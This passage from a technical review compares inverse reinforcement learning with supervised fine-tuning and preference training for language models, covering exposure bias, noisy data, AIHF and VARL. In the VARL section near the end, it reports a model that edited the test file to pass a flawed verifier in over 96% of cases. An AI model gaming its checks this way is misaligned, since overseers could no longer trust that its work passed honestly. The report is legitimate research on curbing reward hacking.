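These planted tokens also resemble the ones the model had learned to delete in training, whereas a model's own mistakes are usually more plausible and therefore harder to spot. In one more encouraging translation, the model wrote the English word "call" in the middle of a French sentence, deleted it and carried on with "rentrait". None of these recovery tests included an SFT model, so they show that a SequenceMatch model can delete mistakes, but not that it recovers more often than an SFT model.

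### Online and offline IQLearn

An ordinary language model cannot delete tokens it has already generated. To test whether training such a model on its own samples still helps, Wulfmeier and colleagues compared offline IQLearn with an online version. The online version applies the squared penalty to the model's samples as well as to the demonstrations, but the SFT term still uses only demonstrations.

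On GSM8K with T5 base, the samples improved accuracy very little but made the answers considerably more varied. Translation quality did not improve much either. Each row below uses the penalty weight λ with the best development score.

| Weight of the model's own samples | Chosen λ | Test BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 34.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 34.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 34.54 |

Offline IQLearn already beat SFT by 2.29 BLEU points, so almost none of the gain comes from training on the model's own prefixes. But errors have little chance to build up in single-sentence translations, so this experiment is weak evidence about long answers.

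Wulfmeier and colleagues explain the small difference with a toy problem. An agent has to move along a path to a goal, and 10% of the time it takes a different action from the one it chose. The demonstrations contain no mistakes. When the agent could return to the path after leaving it, online IQLearn's success rate was over 11% higher than offline IQLearn's. When it couldn't return, the gap was much smaller and within the margin of error.

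The second version is meant to represent text, where a model can add tokens but can't remove them. The result is almost guaranteed, because an agent that can't return to the path gains nothing from learning what to do off it. In ordinary text, however, a model can correct a mistake without deleting it, for example by writing "that should be 12", and still reach the right answer. The toy problem shows why a backspace might make online training more useful, but it probably understates how well a model can recover without one.

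They also report larger gains from IRL on datasets with longer answers, which they connect with compounding errors. But GSM8K and XSUM also differ in task (maths and summarization) and in the measures used. A better test would compare long and short answers within one dataset and account for difficulty, since harder maths problems tend to need longer solutions.

### Does SFT get worse with length?

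All of this assumes that SFT has a serious problem with long answers. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that under certain conditions it doesn't. Suppose that the demonstrator always gives the same answer to a prompt, each complete answer earns a score between 0 and *R*, and the learner has *N* demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average score of the SFT model falls short of the demonstrator's by no more than

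$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

where |Π| is the number of different policies that the model could learn. The length of the answer does not appear. In the older bound, the shortfall was also multiplied by the length.

The proof uses the fact that a model and a demonstrator have written the same text up to their first disagreement. The model's first mistake therefore always follows a correct prefix, and SFT trains on correct prefixes. The proof shows that first mistakes become rare with enough demonstrations. It assumes the worst case, in which one mistake loses the whole score, so it doesn't depend on the model being able to recover.

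This fits with the 39% calculation because the error rate per token can fall as answers get longer. Demonstrations twice as long contain twice as many tokens to learn from. If this lowers the error rate to 0.0005, a 1,000-token answer has the same 39% chance of containing a mistake as a 500-token answer had before.

The guarantee has several conditions:

- The model must be able to represent the demonstrator exactly. If it can't, the remaining error can still grow with length, depending on how one measures the mismatch.
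- The score for a whole answer must have a fixed range. If every token earns its own score, *R* grows with length, and so does the bound.
- The same parameters must work at every position, as they do in a transformer, and longer answers must not require a more complex model.

Human demonstrators also vary their answers. When they do, the bound still doesn't depend on length for a single overall score, but the shortfall may shrink only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it would take four times as many.

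In experiments, Foster and colleagues found that longer episodes did not hurt imitation of a simulated walker or an Atari player. But in their language task, a small transformer had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, and its performance relative to the expert got worse as the sequences got longer. They attribute this to the longer task needing a more complex model, which breaks one of the conditions, and show as evidence that the expert's weights grew larger with length. Writing a long proof or program may be more like closing brackets than like walking, since the model has to keep track of more as it goes.

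The paper also proves that online imitation learning cannot do better in general under the same conditions. "Online" here means that the learner asks the demonstrator for the right next action at states the learner itself reaches, which the IRL methods for language models don't do. The result has exceptions, including a two-step problem where the demonstrator's first move is very hard to copy but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. Foster and colleagues treat IRL separately and cite other work in which it depends less on length when the learner knows the effects of its actions. Language models meet that condition, so the theory allows for an IRL advantage but doesn't show that one exists in practice.

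### What a direct test would look like

The direct evidence is that GPT-2 makes larger errors on its own text than on human text, and that a SequenceMatch model can delete planted mistakes. The claim that IRL reduces exposure bias is still inferred from better final scores. This is also true for the adversarial reasoning systems, whose better scores may have other causes. They trained on their own samples, but they also used a learned reward and, in two of the three, written reasoning that the SFT models lacked.

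A direct test would take fairly little work. A researcher could collect wrong GSM8K solutions from an SFT model and an IRL model, cut each one just after its first wrong step, and have both models continue all of them. If the IRL model reached the right answer more often from these prefixes, but not from equally long correct ones, that would be good evidence of better recovery. The SFT model's temperature would need to be tuned. An IRL model with a backspace should also be tested with the backspace disabled, to show whether it had learned to continue after a mistake or only to delete it.

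## Does it tolerate noisy or scarce demonstrations?

Claims of robustness to imperfect data can refer to three different problems. Demonstrations may be scarce, so that SFT overfits them. They may be mediocre, so that even a perfect imitator would give mediocre answers. Or they may be wrong, with either scattered slips or the same mistake repeated. Regularization can help when data are scarce, but it can't identify bad demonstrations. Most of the direct evidence for IRL concerns scarcity.

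### Few demonstrations

Wulfmeier and colleagues trained T5 base on subsets of XSUM and GSM8K. On the smallest XSUM subsets, SFT overfitted badly and its scores fell as training continued, while IQLearn's did not. An entropy bonus gave SFT no comparable protection and lowered its task performance.

Part of this advantage may come from training SFT for too long. At the batch size of 32 used for T5 base, 1,000 updates would cover a set of 1,000 examples 32 times. Early stopping would avoid the decline, but the researchers mention it only for WMT22. If SFT's best checkpoint is as good as IQLearn's, the penalty makes training easier to manage but does not produce a better model.

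Early stopping might not close the gap completely, since IQLearn still led SFT with early stopping by 2.29 BLEU points on WMT22. Both methods also need validation examples, early stopping to decide when to stop and IQLearn to choose λ, and holding out 100 of 500 demonstrations removes a fifth of the training data. On WMT22, though, almost any positive λ worked.

On GSM8K, IQLearn's gains persisted at every subset size, and if anything the larger subsets slightly favored a stronger penalty. This is mild evidence that the penalty does more than prevent overfitting, since a penalty that did only that should be needed less as data grow. But T5 base solved so few GSM8K problems that small differences between settings mean little. Wulfmeier and colleagues also report larger gains on smaller datasets, but GSM8K is smaller than XSUM and has longer answers, so comparing the two can't separate the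 effects of dataset size and answer length.

There is weaker evidence on how contrast methods handle scarce demonstrations. Chen and colleagues trained SPIN on 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 examples and found that it improved with more data, while further epochs of SFT on the full dataset of about 200,000 added no more than 1%. However, SPIN started from a model already trained on the full dataset, so even the 14,000-example run drew on all of those demonstrations.

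*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) has a better comparison. It tests T-SPIN, a variant of SPIN that uses the model's own log-probability as the reward, without comparing it with a reference model's. With 50,000 demonstrations, T-SPIN averaged 42.56% over several tasks and SFT averaged 40.65%. SFT needed 200,000 demonstrations to reach 42.01%. If the result holds up, self-play helped about as much as quadrupling the data, though T-SPIN used extra computation to generate answers. A developer with a few hundred demonstrations can't infer much from this result, because 50,000 is not a small dataset.

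In principle, a learned reward should help most when demonstrations are scarce but prompts are plentiful, because it can score answers to prompts that have no demonstrations. Self-Rewarding PPO uses its reward this way, although its SFT stage used hundreds of thousands of demonstrations. *Right in the Right Way* (2026), which combines adversarial imitation with a verifier, assumes a moderate number of demonstrations and leaves smaller datasets to future work.

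### The claim about low-quality data

Li and colleagues, who proposed RFT and IRFT, state in their abstract that both are "robust to the presence of low-quality supervised learning data," but their experiments don't test this. For RFT, they kept only the responses that a reward model scored highest, which removed about 94% of the data and presumably most of the bad examples. For IRFT, they used UltraChat, which they describe as high quality. They could have tested robustness directly by training both SFT and RFT on the 10,000 responses that the reward model scored lowest.

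The appendices don't test added noise either. They report adapter training on Zephyr with an SFT baseline that the main results lack, and IRFT averaged 60.87 against SFT's 59.86. They also measure how often each model's implicit reward, log(π/π_ref), is higher for the preferred of two answers in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that the models had not trained on. The rate was 55.6% for IRFT, 42.8% for SPIN and 42.6% for SFT. Guessing would score 50%, so even IRFT's reward would be little use for spotting a poor demonstration.

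The argument for robustness rests mainly on the three-answer example. The reference model favors none of the answers, the only demonstration is the third, and the reward is capped at *R*. With R/β = 2, the IRL policy is

$$\pi(y_3)=\frac{e^2}{2+e^2}\approx 0.79,\qquad \pi(y_1)=\pi(y_2)=\frac{1}{2+e^2}\approx 0.11.$$

SFT would give the third answer a probability of 1. (The published table has a 2 instead of a 1 in the numerator for the first two answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.21.)

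The 21% probability left on the other answers is useful if the demonstration is wrong but a loss if it is right. IRL leaves more probability on other answers in both cases because it does not distinguish correct demonstrations from wrong ones.

The amount of caution also depends heavily on β, which Li and colleagues set to 0.1 in their experiments. With that value and a reward between 0 and 1, the third answer would get more than 99.99% of the probability. The reward would have to stay within a range of 0.2 to leave 21% for the others, and neither algorithm, as Li and colleagues describe it, limits the range this way.

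### Caution does not correct errors

A developer can give SFT similar caution by adding μ KL(π_ref‖π) to its loss. If *d* is the share of demonstrations that give a particular answer, the best policy gives that answer a probability of

$$\pi=\frac{d+\mu\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}{1+\mu}.$$

With one demonstration and μ = 0.47, this produces the same probabilities as the IRL example, 0.79 and 0.11, without inferring a reward. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) includes a practical version called LP-SFT, which applies a penalty of this type to the reference model's ten most likely tokens other than the demonstrated one. The researchers store the reference model's logits, so it only has to process the data once.

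The caution comes from the bounded reward and the pull towards the reference model. Reward inference itself doesn't explain it, since plain SFT is also a form of inverse Q-learning, as Li and colleagues at Monash showed.

Neither of these helps much once the data contain both right and wrong answers. Suppose eight of ten demonstrations give the third answer, which is right, and two give the second, which is wrong. With the same settings as before, the three methods give these probabilities.

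| Method | Answer 1 (never shown) | Answer 2 (wrong) | Answer 3 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| SFT with KL penalty | 11% | 24% | 65% |
| IRL with bounded reward | 10% | 20% | 70% |

IRL gives the wrong answer the same probability as SFT does, but it moves some probability from the right answer to one that nobody demonstrated. Lowering the temperature works better when most demonstrations are correct. At a temperature of 0.5, SFT gives the right answer 94% of the time and IRL 91%.

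The basic objection to expecting IRL to tolerate errors is that a method matching the demonstrators' distribution also matches their mistakes. Zeng and colleagues describe SPIN as recovering a "demonstration-level policy", which is good only if the demonstrations are good.

Methods that contrast demonstrations with the model's own answers may make errors in the demonstrations more harmful. When a demonstration is wrong and the model's answer is right, SPIN trains the model toward the wrong answer and away from the right one. Similarly, if the demonstrated answer is wrong, R-AIRL's agreement check treats every correct response as a bad example. Fanconi and colleagues inserted mistakes into their demonstrations, but they gave the discriminator labels showing which ones were corrupted, and a developer with a noisy dataset wouldn't have those labels.

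Some forms of IRL could still filter out scattered errors. A method whose objective is closer to the reverse KL divergence may drop rare behavior, including both mistakes and good answers. A simple reward model may be unable to fit individual errors. PARED's eight features, for example, can't represent a particular wrong digit, so they also offer little help in avoiding one.

### Mediocre demonstrators

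The WMT22 experiment may be the most relevant IRL result. If SFT pulled PaLM 2 towards the average quality of the web translations in the training data, IQLearn's higher scores reflect some tolerance of mediocre data. But Wulfmeier and colleagues did not vary data quality.

They also suggest that the online version of IQLearn could use weaker human or web text in place of the model's own samples, which affect only the squared penalty. The developer would have to know in advance which examples were weaker, so this would not help IQLearn tolerate an unlabelled mixture of good and poor data.

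Experiments with simulated robots provide more direct evidence. *SR-Reward* (2025) learned a reward from expert movements, then from a mixture of expert and medium-quality ones. Agents trained on the learned reward did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, and adding medium-quality data often improved results, especially for a simulated walker. This is encouraging, but the mixture also contained more data, so the effects of quality and quantity can't be separated. And because the comparison was with the true reward, it is unclear whether IRL handled the mixture better than behaviour cloning would have.

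With language models, plain SFT can work well even with weak demonstrations. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on worked solutions from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The student solved 50.0% of problems after training on all the solutions and 53.5% after training on only those with correct answers. Filtering doesn't change the loss, so an IRL method would have to beat the filtered score to justify its extra complexity.

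### Wrong answers sometimes do little harm

In the same experiment, training only on solutions with wrong answers gave 50.3%, about the same as training on everything. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found an even smaller penalty. It trained separate models on 22,222 correct and 25,778 incorrect solutions written by Qwen3-4B. On maths tests, the models trained on incorrect solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that solutions with wrong answers from a stronger model can be better training data than human-written solutions. It attributes this to the model-written text being closer to what the model being trained would write.

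A solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps, and a model that already knows some maths may mainly be learning to write out its reasoning. But it can also learn the errors. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) paired incorrect reasoning with correct final answers in the training data. The models' final answers were at least as accurate as those of models trained on correct reasoning, but on one dataset their own reasoning was often wrong, which a test of final answers alone would have missed.

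Wrong demonstrations do hurt in other settings. *Reasoning Towards Fairness* (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning about reading-comprehension questions and tested it for social bias. The model did best when trained on correct examples, significantly worse on incorrect ones, and in between on the full set. A robustness experiment therefore has to show first that the errors harm SFT, because otherwise a good score from an IRL model trained on corrupted data is not evidence that IRL tolerates errors better.

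### Supervised methods for noisy data

Developers can also use supervised alternatives that deal with errors more directly. *RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses several models to detect suspect answers and relabel them, then keeps only answers that pass an entropy-based filter. The paper reports strong results with several models on five noisy datasets. The method adds outside judgement about which answers are wrong, which matching the demonstrations can't supply.

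Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), needs no extra model. It multiplies each token's SFT loss by the token's current probability, so a demonstrated token with a probability of 1% gets a hundredth of its usual weight. This should reduce the influence of random errors, which tend to have low probability. It would do little about plausible mistakes, and it slows learning of anything unfamiliar. According to the paper, DFT has this problem with hard examples, and ordinary SFT remains better for learning facts.

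If the developer knows how the errors arose, a supervised method can sometimes reverse them. *Ambient LLMs* (2026) trained GPT-2 on text sampled at a high temperature, in some cases so high that the model never saw a proper English sentence. By matching that temperature during training, the researchers recovered a model of normal text with fairly low error. The idea resembles GEM's, except that the temperature adjustment makes the final model less random than its training data. Mistakes in real demonstrations rarely follow such a simple rule.

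### The missing experiment

None of these papers compares IRL with SFT, filtered SFT and a noise-robust loss on language demonstrations with a known share corrupted, and a published comparison like this is hard to find. A useful experiment could train a model with each method from the same checkpoint on the GSM8K training set, with errors in 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the solutions.

| Training run | What it would show |
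|---|---|
| SFT on all the examples | How much harm the errors do |
| SFT on the correct examples only | How much of that harm comes from having fewer correct examples |
| SFT after automatic filtering or relabelling | Whether cleaning the data is enough |
| SFT with a KL penalty, and DFT | Whether a more cautious supervised loss is enough |
| Offline IQLearn, SPIN and IRFT | Whether IRL adds anything further |

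A test of noisy demonstrations could use the corruption levels from *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (2025), which applied four kinds of corruption to about 12,000 instruction examples, each at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. One kind reversed words, which is an easy error to spot, so a maths test should use more realistic mistakes. These could come from *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), which examined 601 wrong solutions by hand and sorted about 94% of them into six common types of error. It also found that early errors usually carried through to the end of the solution.

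The experiment should include both scattered errors and one consistent error, such as always ignoring a discount. The share of relevant test problems on which the model repeats the consistent error would be more informative than overall accuracy. Settings for every method should be chosen on the same small set of clean validation problems, since extra clean data would give a method an unfair advantage.

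The main result would be how far each method's accuracy drops from its score on clean data. Comparing two drops involves four scores, so the difference must be larger to be statistically significant than when comparing two models directly. If all four scores are near 32% on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems and we treat them as independent, the drops would have to differ by roughly 5 percentage points, before allowing for variation between training runs. Comparing the models question by question would lower that threshold.

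## How does it compare with preference-based training?

A few experiments suggest that IRL can complement preference data by making better use of demonstrations a developer already has. The available evidence does not show that IRL can replace preference data.

Direct comparisons are rare because inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations, while preference-based training uses judgements between answers. Comparing equal numbers of each would be unfair, since writing a good answer usually takes longer than choosing between two. If a demonstration took ten minutes and a judgement took one, 10,000 demonstrations would take as long as 100,000 judgements. Collecting demonstrations from a stronger model takes far less time, but they may reflect that model's own preference training.

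Preference judgements and demonstrations also carry different information. A judgement picks one of two answers, so it carries at most one bit, while a demonstration picks one answer out of all possible answers and can carry more. The tutorial by Zeng and colleagues shows that reward modelling in RLHF is the special case of IRL in which only two answers are available. However, much of the information in a demonstration concerns wording, and a demonstration doesn't show which other answers would be bad. A fair test would give both methods the same compute and the same labelling budget, measured in hours or money. It would repeat the comparison at several budgets, since the better method may change with the amount of data.

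A developer could use IRL in three ways, and each needs its own comparison.

| Use of IRL | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| In place of RLHF | IRL on demonstrations against RLHF on judgements of equal cost |
| Before RLHF | The same RLHF applied to an IRL checkpoint and to an SFT checkpoint |
| Together with RLHF | Joint training against SFT followed by RLHF, on the same data |

The second use has the least support. Wulfmeier and colleagues did not run the later reinforcement learning, and the advantage of other modified SFT losses often disappeared at that stage.

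### IRL in place of preference training

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models by alternating between fitting a reward model and running reinforcement learning for more than one round. In one experiment, a one-billion-parameter Pythia model learned to summarize Reddit posts by training on 10,000 demonstration summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that had gone through RLHF. A GPT-4 judge preferred the small model's summaries to the large model's 24% of the time after SFT and 33% of the time after IRL.

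The IRL model still lost most comparisons with the RLHF model, but the RLHF model was about seven times larger. The RLHF model also wrote the demonstrations, so the human judgements used to train it indirectly influenced the IRL model. The experiment shows that IRL can improve on an initial round of SFT when copying an RLHF model. To test IRL as a replacement for RLHF, the researchers would need to compare it with the same small model trained with RLHF on the original human judgements.

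*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares demonstration-only and preference-based methods on Anthropic-HH with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using 10,000 preferred responses as demonstrations. The scores below come from beaver-7b, the reward model also used to evaluate the RFT experiments. IPO is a variant of DPO with a different loss, and AIHF ("alignment with integrated human feedback") is the paper's own method.

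| Method | Data used after SFT | Score with 5,000 judged pairs | Score with 10,000 judged pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Demonstrations | 0.625 ± 0.048 | 0.625 ± 0.048 |
| DPO | Preferences | 0.463 ± 0.093 | 0.474 ± 0.052 |
| IPO | Preferences | 0.616 ± 0.076 | 0.650 ± 0.017 |
| RLHF | Preferences | 0.710 ± 0.085 | 0.896 ± 0.095 |
| Direct AIHF (SFT loss plus DPO loss) | Both | 0.752 ± 0.036 | 0.798 ± 0.026 |
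| Self-play AIHF (SPIN loss plus DPO loss) | Both | 0.640 ± 0.102 | 0.674 ± 0.096 |
| AIHF | Both | 1.167 ± 0.157 | 1.190 ± 0.069 |

In a direct comparison on one dataset, SPIN beat DPO and roughly matched IPO, but RLHF with 10,000 pairs clearly beat SPIN. SPIN also relied indirectly on human judgements, because its demonstrations were answers that people had already chosen over an alternative.

The two papers also allow a rough comparison at a larger scale. Both start from mistral-7b-sft-beta, a 7-billion-parameter model, and report scores on the six tasks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Their scores for the starting model agree to within 0.01 points on five tasks but differ on ARC, a set of science questions, so the averages below exclude ARC.

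| Training after SFT | Data | Average over five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60.4 |
| SPIN, in the AIHF paper | Demonstrations | 60.7 |
| IRL with a separate reward model | Demonstrations | 62.9 |
| IPO | Preferences | 62.9 |
| DPO | Preferences | 63.3 |
| AIHF | Both | 64.9 |

IRL using only demonstrations came within half a point of DPO, the most encouraging result for IRL as a replacement for preference-based training. But differences in training can change scores by more than the gap between IRL and DPO. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, two rounds of SPIN average 59.2 on these tasks, 1.5 points below the SPIN run in the table. The leaderboard also mostly measures knowledge and reasoning, while developers often collect preferences to make a model more helpful or safer.

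### What demonstrations leave out

The learned reward models show more clearly what each kind of data contributes. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, so guessing would get 50%. The three reward models below all started from the same Mistral checkpoint, but the first comes from a different paper.

| Reward learned from | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
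|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, two rounds | 79.6 | 62.7 | 48.9 | 87.9 | 69.8 |
| Preferences | 95.1 | 56.6 | 63.7 | 69.2 | 71.2 |
| Both, with AIHF | 94.4 | 55.4 | 64.0 | 76.8 | 72.6 |

On average, the reward learned from demonstrations was almost as accurate as the reward learned from preferences. It was much more accurate on reasoning, but on safety it was no better than chance and scored below the starting model's 62.2%. The demonstrations came from UltraChat, a general dialogue dataset, and contrasting them with the model's own answers may teach little about which requests to refuse. Li and colleagues point out that safety depends on the exact boundary between acceptable and unacceptable, which is hard to learn from demonstrations alone. Preference pairs can show the boundary by including an acceptable answer and an unacceptable one.

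A demonstration set with many careful refusals might do better. Until someone tests that, the safety result is a good reason to keep preference data.

### Learning one reward from both

AIHF fits one reward model to both kinds of data. It solves

$$\max_r\ w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\big[\log\pi_r(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{judged pairs}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

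where π_r is again the best policy for the reward *r* under a KL penalty, y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a gap in reward into the probability that a judge prefers the first answer. The weight *w* sets the influence of the demonstrations. With *w* = 0 the method is RLHF, and without the second term it is the IRL problem from the first section.

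Training repeats three steps:

1. Reinforcement learning improves the language model against the current reward.
2. The improved model answers prompts that have demonstrations.
3. The reward model raises the scores of demonstrations above those of the new answers, and the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones.

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns from a fixed set of pairs, and the language model's answers gradually become less like the ones in that set. AIHF gets more comparisons from the demonstrations without new human judgements.

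#### Multiplying or pooling the evidence

Li and colleagues also work out what the two methods do when a prompt has a short list of possible answers. RLHF multiplies the probabilities learned from demonstrations by those learned from preferences, then rescales the results. AIHF takes a weighted average of the two, with more weight on the larger dataset. With only two possible answers, this is the same as adding up the counts from both datasets.

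Suppose 100 of 1,000 demonstrations give an excellent answer and the other 900 an ordinary one, and judges choose the excellent answer in 90% of comparisons. If the KL penalty matches the scale of the reward, each method gives the excellent answer the following probability.

| Number of comparisons | SFT or IRL on demonstrations | SFT, then RLHF | AIHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 50% | 17% |
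| 1,000 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 9,000 | 10% | 50% | 82% |

The researchers argue that averaging is more robust because a few noisy judgements can't outweigh a large set of demonstrations. That is true, but in this example the judgements are right, and when there are only 100 they have little effect on AIHF's result. Pooling works well if demonstrators and judges have the same standards. If people recognize good answers more reliably than they write them, which is a common reason to collect preferences, a developer would need to lower *w*.

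#### How much the joint reward helps

In the one-billion-parameter experiment, AIHF's lead over RLHF is much larger than the error margins. Both methods had the same demonstrations and judgements, so extra data cannot explain it. AIHF used the demonstrations to train its reward model, and it also kept updating that model as the language model changed. A control could show which of these produced the gain by pairing the demonstrations with the SFT model's answers, adding the pairs to the preference data once, and then running ordinary RLHF.

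Another concern is that the evaluator, beaver-7b, may have favoured AIHF. The AIHF paper describes its demonstrations as the "top" 10,000 preferred responses. If beaver-7b ranked them, as it did for RFT, AIHF's reward model learned directly from the responses beaver-7b ranked highest, while RLHF's did not.

*Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* claims, in the abstract of its ICLR 2025 version, that AIHF helps most when the amounts of demonstration and preference data are unbalanced. The Pythia scores fit this claim, since AIHF led RLHF by 0.46 with half as many judged pairs as demonstrations and by 0.29 with equal numbers. But the difference between those leads is only about 1.3 standard errors, even if the published margins are standard deviations over the three trials.

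Experiments on film reviews and simulated robots also favored AIHF, but in these the demonstrations were better than the preferred items in the judged pairs. For one simulated robot, the demonstrations scored 3,559 on average, the preferred movements 3,025 and the rejected ones 2,345. RLHF's reward model was not trained on the demonstrations, although the robot's policy had already been trained to imitate them. The results show that good demonstrations can make up for mediocre preference data, but they provide little evidence about how the methods compare when both kinds of data are equally good.

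On the 7-billion-parameter model, Direct AIHF, a simpler method, did almost as well as AIHF. It adds the SFT loss to the DPO loss, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Over the six leaderboard tasks, it averaged 64.29, compared with 64.75 for AIHF and 63.19 for DPO. More than half of AIHF's lead over DPO came from TruthfulQA. Direct AIHF's average was highest with the smallest tested weight on demonstrations, 0.0001, and fell to 63.46 with a weight of 0.01.

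The comparison at this size does not include a standard RLHF run. The researchers use the label RLHF for zephyr-7b-beta, a public model trained with DPO. AIHF used an online form of DPO because the researchers' hardware could not run PPO on a model this large. Running the same online training with a reward learned only from preferences would show what the demonstrations added.

### Variety after preference training

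Preference training is known to reduce output diversity. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with SFT on summarization and instruction following. RLHF models did better on new inputs, especially when these differed greatly from the training data, but their outputs were much less varied. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) likewise describes RLHF models as generalizing well but having low-entropy outputs. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) reported in *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea* that alignment also reduces conceptual diversity.

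The RLHF objective explains part of this. Suppose a starting model gives answers A and B equal probability, and people prefer A 60% of the time. The reward model learns to score A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With a KL weight β of 1, the best policy gives A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, it gives A 98% of the time. A slight preference becomes a near-certainty because the objective rewards choosing the better answer and sets no target for how often the other answer should appear.

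IRL aims to match the demonstrations, so if 60% of them give answer A, the policy should give A 60% of the time, whatever the value of β. In theory, IRL should therefore preserve more variety than RLHF. In practice, a developer who trains the reward once and then optimizes it heavily, as in RFT, loses that protection. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* and the AIHF paper evaluate quality but not diversity, so they don't settle whether IRL preserves more variety.

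### Adding a discriminator to another reward

*Right in the Right Way*, by Damani and colleagues at MIT, tests whether demonstrations can limit this narrowing. Its method, VARL, uses the reward

$$R=\mathbb{1}[\text{answer passes the verifier}]\times D,$$

where *D* is a discriminator's estimate of the probability that the answer is a demonstration. A failed answer earns nothing, however human it looks. The discriminator trains only on answers that pass, so it can't win by just spotting failures. RARO, by contrast, had no verifier.

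#### Stories with a preference judge

The story-writing experiment is the closest to preference training, because its "verifier" is a language model that chooses between the trained model's story and a human one. Without the discriminator, this is reinforcement learning from a language model's preferences. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first went through SFT on 25,000 human stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the stories during training, and GPT-5.5 scored the final models.

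VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's reward alone raised it slightly more but made the stories less varied. More than half of the stories from judge-only training had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. VARL's stories were more varied and closer to the human ones. Training on the discriminator's reward alone, which is adversarial imitation using only demonstrations, kept the stories close to human ones but barely improved the win rate.

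The researchers also tried three strengths of KL penalty towards the SFT model. A stronger penalty made the stories more human-like but limited the win rate, and even the strongest did not bring the stories as close to human ones as VARL did. This is a better control than most diversity claims for IRL have had.

The diversity measure, however, favors VARL. GPT-5.5 labelled 200 stories from each model on 15 features, including genre, tone and pacing. VARL's discriminator took summaries of each story's plot, style and tone as input, so the reward and the measure overlapped substantially. The measure also captures diversity across the whole set of stories, not across repeated answers to one prompt.

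When the discriminator received the full stories instead, it relied on their length, and training became less stable. The developer's choice of features therefore determines much of what the model learns to imitate.

#### Code with a real verifier

In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to repair short Python programs. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as with the verifier alone, while keeping edits about as small as human ones. With the verifier alone, the model tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to. The discriminator alone kept edits small but did not improve accuracy, so the model learned style from the demonstrations and correctness from the verifier. A simpler way to keep edits small is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every changed token.

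The third experiment used a version of Countdown in which the model can cheat by changing the test file. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct cheated in over 96% of cases at every KL strength when trained with the flawed verifier alone. With VARL, it cheated in 1% of cases and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with an incorruptible verifier.

The discriminator can discourage cheating even though 10% of the demonstrations also contain it. An ideal discriminator scores each type of answer by dividing its share of the demonstrations by the sum of that share and its share of the model's passing answers. If 90% of the model's passing answers contain cheating, a cheating answer scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest one scores 0.9. In the experiment, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, which is consistent with this reasoning.

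A model that matched the demonstrations exactly would cheat about 10% of the time, so imitation alone does not explain the 1% rate. But the model trained only with SFT on the same demonstrations also rarely cheated, so it is hard to credit the discriminator with filtering out the bad examples.

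## Do the gains hold at equal compute and in other groups' hands?

Offline IQLearn takes little more compute to train than SFT. Most other IRL methods take several times as much, mainly because the model has to generate answers during training. A developer could use that extra compute for SFT instead, so a fair comparison has to give SFT the same amount.

### What each method costs

Wulfmeier and colleagues timed one training update of each method on three sizes of T5. On T5-base, an SFT update took 189 milliseconds, an offline IQLearn update 196 and a GAIL update 451. GAIL and online IQLearn also need to sample a batch of answers, which took another 443 milliseconds. The table gives the total time per update as a multiple of SFT's.

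| Method | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IQLearn | 1.04 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Online IQLearn | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| GAIL | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 |

On T5-base, the difference in training time between SFT and offline IQLearn is within the margin of error. In principle, the penalty should add almost no computation, because the value *v(s)* is the logarithm of a number that the softmax already computes. The higher ratios on the larger models may partly reflect batch size. Wulfmeier and colleagues used smaller batches for SFT than for the IRL methods, whose batches also had room for sampled answers. The times also depend on the hardware and the code.

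Computing time is therefore a poor explanation for offline IQLearn's gain on WMT22. Training SFT 40% longer would be unlikely to close the 2.29-point BLEU gap, since SFT was already overfitting. The search over λ, which tried seven positive values without mixed-in samples, used far more computing than the penalty did. But all seven beat SFT by at least 1.35 points, so a developer who picked one at random would have gained at least that much.

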